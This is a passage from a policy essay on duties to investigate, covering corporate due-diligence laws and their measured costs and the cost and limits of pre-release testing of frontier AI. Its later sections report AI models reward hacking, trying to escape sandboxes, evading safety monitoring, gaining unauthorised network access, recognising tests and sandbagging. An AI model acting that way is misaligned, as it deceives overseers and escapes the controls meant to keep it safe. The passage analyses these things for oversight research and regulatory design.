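Copying the accuracy bonus for AI testing would be harder, because two honest teams testing the same model may find different hazards depending on what they try and how long they spend. Engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, which they can judge against a legal limit. A bonus for matching a second team's findings would encourage both AI teams to run the most predictable tests. Paying extra for confirmed hazards that the other team missed would be better, although auditors might then neglect the common hazards that everyone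 expects them to check.

In Gujarat, honest audits also changed conduct only where a bad result had serious consequences. Drug and stent makers always faced such a consequence because they could not sell without approval. The plants in Bennear's study are a partial exception to this pattern, perhaps because some of their improvements saved money. Under California's Act, a developer could lawfully release a model even after an independently chosen auditor accurately reported a bad result, if the developer's own framework allowed it.

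## Corporate due-diligence laws: measured benefits and costs

Legislators have also required companies to investigate the truth of a share prospectus, the soundness of their own accounts, the conduct of their suppliers and the source of their customers' money. Under most of these laws, as under California's SB 53, a company that finds a problem usually decides for itself how to fix it. Researchers know much more about the laws' costs than about their benefits.

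| Duty | What companies must do | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share offerings (US, 1933) | Directors and underwriters investigate, or risk paying investors | Investors misjudged new shares by less | Higher legal and audit fees |
| Accounting controls (US, 2002) | Managers assess controls and an auditor checks them | More cautious profit figures; effect on reliability disputed | About $528,000 for a small company at the start |
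| Conflict minerals (US, 2010) | Trace four metals to their source | No proven fall in violence | About $710m in the first year |
| Supply-chain harm (France, 2017) | Publish and carry out a plan | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| Money laundering (worldwide) | Check customers and report suspicions | About $3bn a year recovered | About $300bn a year |

### Share offerings

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration document for new shares contains a false statement or omits an important fact. The company selling the shares is strictly liable. Its directors and its underwriters, the banks that market the shares, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document. The U.S. Code defines reasonableness as the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

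Courts have refused to accept a token investigation. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the due-diligence defence of BarChris's underwriters because their lawyers had accepted the managers' answers without checking them against the company's records.

*The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (Simon, 1989) found that, after the Act, the returns on new shares varied significantly less around what investors could have expected. If one new share beats the market by 50% and another trails it by 50%, buyers match the market on average but have misjudged both companies. If the gaps shrink to 20%, the average stays the same, but buyers have judged both companies better.

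Simon expected the Act to matter most where investors found it hard to get information. The results suggest that investors who could get information easily already had sensible expectations before 1933. But the Act introduced disclosure rules along with the duty to investigate, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the improvement after the Act may also have come from risky companies that stopped selling shares to the public.

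#### Real investigation and copied text

More recent studies compare companies that were all subject to section 11, so they show the value of careful investigation rather than the effect of the legal duty. Hanley and Hoberg (2010), in *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, analysed the wording of prospectuses for initial public offerings. They classed text as standard if it resembled text in other recent prospectuses or earlier ones from the same industry, and treated the rest as informative.

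When informative content was one standard deviation higher, the company's first price estimate was about 3% closer to the final offer price, and underpricing (the first-day price rise, which is money the company could have kept) was 8% lower. The same increase in standard content went with a 4% higher first-day return. Legal passages made little difference.

Companies with more informative prospectuses also paid higher legal and audit fees. Hanley and Hoberg take this as a sign that these companies had done more work, since publishing facts they already knew should not have cost much more. But nobody assigned the companies to investigate more or less thoroughly, so they may have differed in other ways.

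The law lets companies put much less effort into due diligence. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) concludes that copied text substitutes for producing information, so a company can skimp on due diligence if it accepts the costs, which include underpricing of its securities.

Underpricing also protects against lawsuits. To win under section 11, investors must show both a loss and a serious omission, so a company can reduce its risk by disclosing more or by selling its shares cheaply enough that buyers seldom lose money. *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (2011) found that companies substituted one protection for the other. Full disclosure reduced all kinds of shareholder lawsuits, while underpricing reduced only section 11 suits, the kind most damaging to underwriters.

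A seller of shares therefore gets a better price by investigating well, and can choose to investigate poorly and accept a lower one. An AI developer whose model endangers outsiders seldom gets a similar reward for a good investigation.

### Accounting controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and errors in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine the controls and report on the managers' assessment.

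Section 404 is close to a pure duty to look and disclose. It does not require better controls, and the pressure to improve them comes from investors. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, that a company may keep a system its auditor considers seriously weak, provided it tells investors. The older law on controls, from 1977, requires only "reasonable assurances" that the accounts are right.

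#### Companies on either side of the line

When the rule began in 2004, companies with less than $75m of publicly held shares could delay complying. Companies just above and just below that line are much alike, so comparing them gives a good estimate of the rule's effect. Iliev (2010) used this comparison in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*.

The rule raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company near the threshold, which had a market value of about $135m. Companies above the threshold also reported profits more cautiously, using fewer of the estimates that managers can use to make results look better. But the share prices of smaller companies rose when regulators postponed their deadline, so investors apparently expected the rule to cost these companies more than it benefited them.

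Iliev's study measures the cost to small companies when the rule was new, and that cost later changed. Companies spent heavily at first on systems they could reuse, and in 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the most important risks. By 2012, companies worth less than $10bn were paying an average of about $350,000 for the auditor's report on controls, according to surveys that Coates and Srinivasan cite. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined an unrepresentative sample of 98 companies and found a median rise of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

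On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors describe a study of companies with $25m to $125m of public shares from 2004 to 2015. Those under section 404(b) paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% higher overheads. Both gaps narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened in 2011 after regulators renewed their scrutiny of auditors. The cost therefore did not simply fall with experience, and companies and auditors seem to have worked harder when regulators pressed them.

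#### Did the accounts become more reliable?

McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor's check of companies' controls made accounts more reliable, whether they measured reliability by later corrections or by unusual estimates. According to the GAO report, about 2.5% of small exempt companies had to make serious corrections to their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to the check. The rate was 4.0% for emerging growth companies, which are also exempt but mostly younger. Younger companies may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor checks their controls.

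*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) reached a more favourable result by estimating what the exemption cost investors. The sample had 5,302 exempt companies, according to a law firm's summary (Free Writings, 2018). These companies saved an estimated $388m in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Against that saving, the paper estimated that operating performance was $719m lower at companies that left weak controls unfixed, and that share values fell by $935m, later than they would have if companies had disclosed the weaknesses.

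The two costs should not be added together. When bad news comes late, buyers who paid too much for their shares lose and the sellers gain, so much of the $935m only moved between investors. The $719m is closer to a real loss and is nearly twice the saving in fees. It is also less certain, because the economists had to infer which companies had wrongly reported sound controls.

Other evidence suggests that checking helped. Auditors uncovered 24% of major corporate frauds after the Act, up from 6% before, according to research that Coates and Srinivasan review. The Act also created a board that inspects audit firms, so auditors' own work was now checked, as in Gujarat. Of 1,233 small audit firms, 607 then stopped auditing listed companies, and those that left had done poorer work than those that stayed.

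Even so, a clean report could mean little. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, received one from its auditor on 28 January 2008 and collapsed on 14 March. In a study cited by GAO of companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had warned about the controls beforehand in 34% of cases and approved them in 66%. A check that catches a third of problems can still be worth paying for, like the imperfect tests in the earlier $20 million example, but investors who treat a clean report as proof of safety will take too much risk.

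#### The cost of caution

Critics also argued that the Act made managers timid. Two studies found that American companies cut investment or risk-taking after 2002 relative to British companies, and one of the studies also used Canadian companies for comparison. Albuquerque and Zhu then compared companies on either side of the $75m line and found that exempt companies had cut investment by a similar amount. The decline had begun in 1999 or earlier, so the studies using foreign companies had wrongly attributed it to the Act.

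That result does not rule out indirect costs for other companies or from other parts of the Act. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation can impose important indirect costs on companies of any size, which an exemption for small companies would not remove.

### Supply chains

#### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Armed groups there had been taxing or running mines. A company must first make a reasonable inquiry into the metal's origin. If it has reason to believe that the metal came from the region, it must investigate its supply chain and publish a report, but it may still buy the metal.

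The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected companies to spend $3bn to $4bn on compliance at first and $207m to $609m a year after that. The National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, predicted $9bn to $16bn. After companies filed their first reports in 2014, researchers at Tulane University surveyed them and estimated first-year spending at about $710m, less than a quarter of the SEC's lowest initial estimate. That averaged roughly $550,000 for each of the 1,300 companies that filed.

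The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2015 that about two-thirds of the companies could not determine in their first investigations which country their metals came from. Tracing metals is difficult because a phone maker may be many suppliers away from the mine, and smelters mix ore from several sources.

The evidence from Congo suggests that due-diligence rules did harm. Many foreign buyers stopped buying Congolese tin, tantalum and tungsten, which cut the incomes of small-scale miners. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) found that violence against civilians rose, possibly because armed groups that had lived off taxes on these mines turned to looting. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) estimated that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), by Nik Stoop,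 Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt, also found more conflict in the affected areas.

These estimates have to separate the effects of the American law from those of other events in Congo. President Joseph Kabila suspended mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and a rebellion began there in 2012. Certification schemes later let some mines sell abroad again, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that it had found no empirical evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

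Duties to investigate can lead companies to drop innocent suppliers. If checking a supplier is expensive and a bad finding is embarrassing, the cheapest way to comply is to drop every supplier in the region. An AI developer could similarly block all biologists from a model instead of working out which of their requests are dangerous.

#### France and the European Union

A 2017 French law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. The plan must map the risks of serious harm to people and the environment from the work of the company, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers, and say how the company will prevent them. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines before the law took effect. Courts can still order a company to comply, and can award damages if a proper plan would have prevented an injury.

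In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the French postal company La Poste to improve its plan under France's duty of vigilance law, including its map of risks. The judgment suggests that courts can recognise an inadequate investigation before anyone has won damages for an injury. But researchers studying the French law have no comparison group as convenient as the exempt small American companies in Iliev's study, and no one has reliably estimated how many injuries the law has prevented.

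The EU adopted a broader due-diligence directive in 2024 and then narrowed it before any company had to comply. The original version covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450m in turnover. In December 2025, legislators agreed to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5bn, with compliance required from July 2029. They also agreed to remove the EU-wide right to damages and to let companies replace a full map of their supply chains with a more general exercise based on reasonably available information. This last change brings the directive closer to a rule based on what a company already knows.

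The debate was mostly about cost. The European Commission said its simplification proposals would save businesses about €6.3bn a year in administrative costs, but most of the savings would come from changes to other laws, chiefly those on sustainability reporting. A 2020 study for the Commission estimated that supply-chain due diligence would cost a large company about 0.009% of its revenue, or €135,000 a year for a company with €1.5bn in revenue. The estimate relied on what companies said they spent or expected to spend, and it left out the cost to small suppliers that must answer their customers' questionnaires.

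### Money laundering

Banks in most countries must verify their customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. American banks must report certain transactions when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money is linked to crime. They must also run a monitoring programme, so they cannot avoid the duty to report by failing to look for suspicious transactions.

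In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol (2020) estimates that authorities recover about $3bn of the roughly $3tn that criminals make each year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend about $300bn a year on compliance. That is $100 for each dollar recovered.

The ratio counts only recovered money as a benefit, but governments also want the rules to make crime less profitable, keep some criminals out of banks and supply evidence for prosecutions. Both figures are rough, because nobody can audit criminal income and estimates of compliance spending rely heavily on surveys, some of them by companies that sell compliance software. Some of that spending would happen without a law, since banks would still check many customers to protect themselves from fraud.

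Given these objections, the ratio can't prove that the rules are wasteful, but the benefits may still be small. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that spent about $2.4bn on compliance in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the median bank's reports. Other reports may have been useful in ways the banks never heard about.

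*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that if regulators fine banks heavily for failing to report suspicious transactions, banks will also report harmless ones to protect themselves, and the authorities will struggle to find the important reports. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have the same incentive to report too much.

### Cybersecurity, insurers and lawyers

Outside regulated sectors such as banking and health care, American companies have had no general federal duty to look for weaknesses in their computer security. Instead, they have faced lawsuits after breaches, and many have bought insurance against them. In theory, insurers would charge careless companies more, giving them a reason to improve.

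Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance mostly failed to improve companies' security. They say insurers had too little information about attacks, because companies had to disclose thefts of personal data but seldom anything else. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

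Insurers also could not see how secure a customer was. They relied on questionnaires, which missed technical details such as how a company had set up its encryption. Competition discouraged closer inspection, since a customer could move to an insurer that asked fewer questions. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. The same thing happens in the earlier economic example, where an insurer charges tested and untested developers the same premium.

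#### How findings stayed out of writing

Investigating a security breach can show a company which defences failed, but a written record of the findings could be used against it in a lawsuit. American law protects many communications between a client and a lawyer, and many documents prepared for litigation. A hacked company can therefore ask its lawyers to hire the investigators, hoping that a court will not make it hand over their report.

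*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others to describe how efforts to preserve legal privilege affect cybersecurity investigations. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, and limited what they could tell the company's technical staff, so the people who had to repair the defences could be late to learn what was wrong.

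Court decisions encouraged this caution. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 breach. The investigator had already been working for the bank under a similar contract, and the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees, its regulators and its accountant. After that ruling, a cautious lawyer would advise sharing a report with as few people as possible.

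Secrecy also left gaps in the insurers' data. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often could not learn which safeguards a hacked customer had been using, because the lawyers the insurers supplied did not want that information recorded. The insurers were paying for investigations into the hacks, and the findings could have shown them which safeguards to require.

The A.H. Robins officials whose lawyers shielded them from facts about the Dalkon Shield were in a similar position. A duty to investigate would not solve this alone, since a company could comply by commissioning a spoken briefing. The law would also have to require the company to record the findings in writing and send them to whoever can fix the problem.

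#### The reply from defenders of insurance

Cristian Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) replies to an earlier version of this argument, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance but says he finished the research before joining it. He says cyber insurers have recently begun to solve the information problem by continuously scanning customers' systems for weaknesses, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and by agreeing to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

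Requiring a safeguard is better evidence than charging a premium, but neither Trout nor Tech Policy Press reports a measured fall in breaches. Some companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication even if their insurers had not required it.

Trout's second argument is that even crude insurance premiums help. If an insurer sets premiums by a company's size and how widely it deploys a product, a developer that releases more pays more, even if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones. That would discourage some releases, but it would discourage safe and dangerous ones alike.

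Trout's best example is nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. Early insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate proved right to within a factor of about ten. They had little data but a great deal of their own money at risk. The analogy is weaker for AI models, which change much faster than reactors and have no settled engineering standards to inspect against.

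The two sides mostly agree about legal privilege. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who withheld investigators' findings even from the customer, and says only public policy can stop this practice. He recommends disclosure rules and strict liability for catastrophes, under which a finding of carelessness would matter less. Schwarcz and Wolff also support compulsory reporting, partly because it would have given insurers better data 20 years ago.

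The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argued that insurance will probably not work without liability, because a company that cannot be made to pay has little to insure. Meanwhile, insurers are leaving parts of the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

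### Why costs are easier to count

Coates and Srinivasan judge that the benefits and the indirect costs of Sarbanes-Oxley are each at least ten times as hard to estimate as its direct costs. Companies have records of what they paid their auditors, but no record exists of the frauds that audits prevented.

The benefits of these laws are hard to measure partly because people hide the misconduct the laws are meant to prevent. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied companies that had to hire new auditors when the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. The new auditors had no reason to cover up Andersen's mistakes. From what they revealed, the economists estimated that 15% of listed companies commit fraud in any year, and that a fraud destroys 22% to 40% of the company's value. An earlier review found that only 100 to 150 cases a year reached a court or regulator.

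At the low end of these estimates, expected fraud losses are about 3.3% of a company's value (15% of 22%), or $4.5m for the average company in Iliev's study. The $528,000 audit bill would pay for itself if the rule prevented about an eighth of those losses. If each fraud lasts three years, the yearly loss is a third as large, and the rule would have to prevent more than a third of it. No study of section 404 is precise enough to show whether the rule prevented an eighth of the losses, a third of them or none.

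A comparison that counts only what researchers can measure will therefore tend to make a duty to investigate look worse than it is. Politics adds to this bias because companies know what they pay to comply, while investors don't know when they have avoided a fraud. Coates and Srinivasan observe that politicians used clear evidence of direct costs to attack the Act, although most company officers and investors surveyed thought it had been worthwhile or at least no great burden.

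In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 60% of the companies that still need an auditor's report on their controls. The SEC acknowledged that these reports improve the quality of accounts, but argued that the savings could be substantial and that the companies still covered would represent about 93.5% of the market's publicly held shares (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*).

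Measurement bias can also favour supporters of these laws, because company accounts omit some costs, such as the income that Congolese miners lost or the medicines that nobody developed. Conversely, companies may overstate compliance costs by including work they would have done anyway. Supporters can also defend any rule, even a useless one, by appealing to unmeasured benefits.

Legislators can make a law's benefits easier to measure when they write it. Economists got a comparison group from the $75m threshold almost by accident, and Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to plan for such comparisons. There are too few frontier AI developers for that kind of comparison, so it is more practical to record what investigations change. A regulator could require each developer to report which required tests found a hazard, whether the developer already knew of it, and what it changed before release.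 The report should separate the cost of new tests from the cost of documenting existing ones.

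## What pre-release AI testing costs and what it can detect

Most official estimates of the cost of AI rules are for makers of ordinary business software, such as programs that screen job applicants. For frontier models, the best evidence is the staff time and delay involved in recent tests. There is much less evidence about how many hazards the tests catch.

### What officials have estimated

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it relied on a cost study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They calculated that for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, meeting the Act's requirements would cost up to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost. Of that, €10,733 was for accuracy and robustness (the item closest to testing), €7,764 was for human oversight, and the remaining €10,780 was for work on training data, record-keeping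 and information for users.

A company would also need a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing and checking its products. CEPS and its partners estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The cost per product would be lower for a company with 20 AI products than for a company with one.

The Commission's own proposal estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for supplying an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that it would cost the European economy €31bn over five years. CEPS researchers replied that their 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to a developer that had previously met none of the requirements.

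None of these figures covers frontier models, because the 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, including the duty to test adversarially. In November 2025 the Commission said that its proposed Digital Omnibus would save up to €5bn in administrative costs by 2029, but the package also covers data protection and cybersecurity reporting, so that estimate doesn't show what testing frontier models costs. Postponing the duties for high-risk systems also saves companies money temporarily without making any test cheaper.

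California's official figures are similarly limited. They leave out tests for catastrophic risks because the rules they cover protect consumers and their personal data. In 2024 the state's privacy agency estimated that its proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses $3.5bn in the first year, or an average of about $67,000 for each of the roughly 52,000 businesses it expected to regulate. The agency then narrowed the rules and cut its first-year estimate for the part on automated decisions from $834m to $143m, mainly because far fewer businesses would have to comply.

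Legislative committees usually estimate what frontier-model bills will cost the state, not developers. To estimate developers' costs, Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked AI chatbots in 2025 how long it would take to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and from about 300 to 1,600 hours in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $500m a year. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and these cover compliance work, not the cost of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

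### What it costs to test a frontier model

Running a ready-made test is cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine public benchmarks, and the 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But a developer looking for dangerous abilities or hidden motives also has to pay people to invent realistic situations, then review and interpret what the model did.

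METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If a researcher costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), those 44 weeks of work cost about $420,000, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spent helping them. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, so its donors pay for such work and the expense doesn't appear in any company's compliance budget.

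Tests can also harm outsiders, which the official cost estimates omit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

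Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten cents per review (also an invented figure), this would cost $920,000. The company also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation and installed classifiers, automatic filters that stop a model's attempts to escape, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). Much of this is a one-off cost, since a developer can reuse a secure test environment for its next model.

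Delaying a release can burden a developer far more than testing does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of its several-month lead over competitors by waiting.

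*AI #190*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, or about $5.6bn a month. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a month's delay would cost $560m in revenue, 28 times as much as the $20m test in the earlier economic example. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would save the expense of running the model and some customers would buy later.

| Cost | When the company pays | Amount | Share of yearly revenue, firm with €2m | Share of yearly revenue, Anthropic |
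|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU quality management system | Once | €193,000–330,000 | 10–17% | Under 0.001% |
| Maintaining that system | Every year | €71,400 | 3.6% | Under 0.001% |
| EU requirements for one high-risk system | Every year | Up to €29,277 | 1.5% | Under 0.001% |
| A $20m hazard test (invented) | Each release | $20m | Usually exempt | 0.03% |
| A month's delay (invented) | Each delayed release | $560m | Usually exempt | 0.8% |

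The last column assumes that Anthropic earns revenue at its third-quarter rate all year. A small firm that builds on someone else's model rarely faces frontier duties, but the quality management system alone could take a large part of its income. Paperwork is a trivial expense for a frontier developer, so cost is a weak argument against requiring it to keep good records.

If a test reveals a real hazard, the time spent fixing it is due to the hazard, and the duty to investigate adds only the time spent on testing and false alarms. False alarms can be expensive. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors win customers by advertising looser filters.

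### A test that separated models

In 2026 Anthropic studied how faults in its training environments affect a model's behaviour. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks in artificial environments. Sometimes a model finds a way to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where this had happened or could happen.

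In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), attack internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, rewrite the function that calculated its rewards, and evade safety monitoring. ITmedia reports that Anthropic did not see comparably dangerous behaviour in the same model before this training or in the models it had released.

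The experiment supports the view that some tests measure something real, and it had practical value because more than 10% of the environments Anthropic had been using for training turned out to have faults such as reward hacking or broken tasks. But the researchers knew how they had changed the model, and they had changed it a lot, so the result doesn't show whether the same simulations would catch a milder problem that nobody had planted.

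### What tests miss

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all look clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>

This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So 10,000 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If customers start ten million such conversations a day, a model could pass the test and still fail 3,000 times a day. The test therefore gives far too little assurance against failures that could kill many people.

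The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The institute's researchers had already warned in May, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

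A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. In the worst case, though, it would behave well whenever it had that suspicion, so only the 4% of trials without it would provide evidence. Only 40 of a thousand clean trials would then count, and the failure rate among customers could be as high as about 7% instead of 0.3%.

Nobody has published a good estimate of where the truth lies between those extremes. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to score how far awareness of being tested affects what the model does. This awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

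To check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers can suppress its internal signals of test awareness and run the scenario again. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, some misbehaviour increased. A regulator learns more from that experiment than from another thousand ordinary trials, because it measures how far the ordinary results can be trusted.

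A model could also deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. Researchers call this sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's explanation that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect.

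A test can become too easy to measure a model's abilities even if the model doesn't hide them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the results can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. If a safety rule depends on a model staying below some score, a saturated test cannot show how far above that level the next model will be.

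Small choices in how a test is written also affect the result. In November, Anthropic's researchers warned that scores can change with the order of the answer options or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need help. A test made of single questions can miss a user who extracts dangerous information gradually over five messages.

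Developers can also overlook their own evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for hacking incidents and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which the company noticed only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old by then. The August report also disclosed a gap in the company's filters that nobody there had noticed for eleven months.

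### The METR review of Anthropic's risk report

These weaknesses limit how much a developer can conclude when tests find no problems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report, *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models from February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly.

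Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

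The "low" rating is therefore temporary. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each more capable model needs a better investigation than the last, even if no previous model caused harm. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight." They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models, so they showed that the company's argument was weak, but not that its models were misaligned. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

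### Telling a serious investigation from an empty one

A clean result can mean that the model is safe, that the test was poor, or that the model detected the test and changed its behaviour. A judge cannot tell which from the result alone. No instrument can measure a model's intentions the way the engineers in Gujarat measured smoke.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. A court that asks whether a developer followed accepted practice may therefore find that there is none.

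Expert reviewers can still spot poor work. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of people using the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

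Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its investigation was inadequate. A regulator enforcing a duty to investigate could act on that failure even though nobody was hurt, but only if its staff could read a survey as critically as METR did.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned this autumn. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws. If he is right, a company can have skilled authors write a detailed report for every release and still be careless.

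A regulator could learn more by giving a developer's safety team several models, one with a planted fault, and seeing whether the team finds it. Anthropic's model trained on 80 faulty environments would be suitable for this test. A superficial investigation would fail, however well written its report. Passing would show only that the team can find faults like the planted one.

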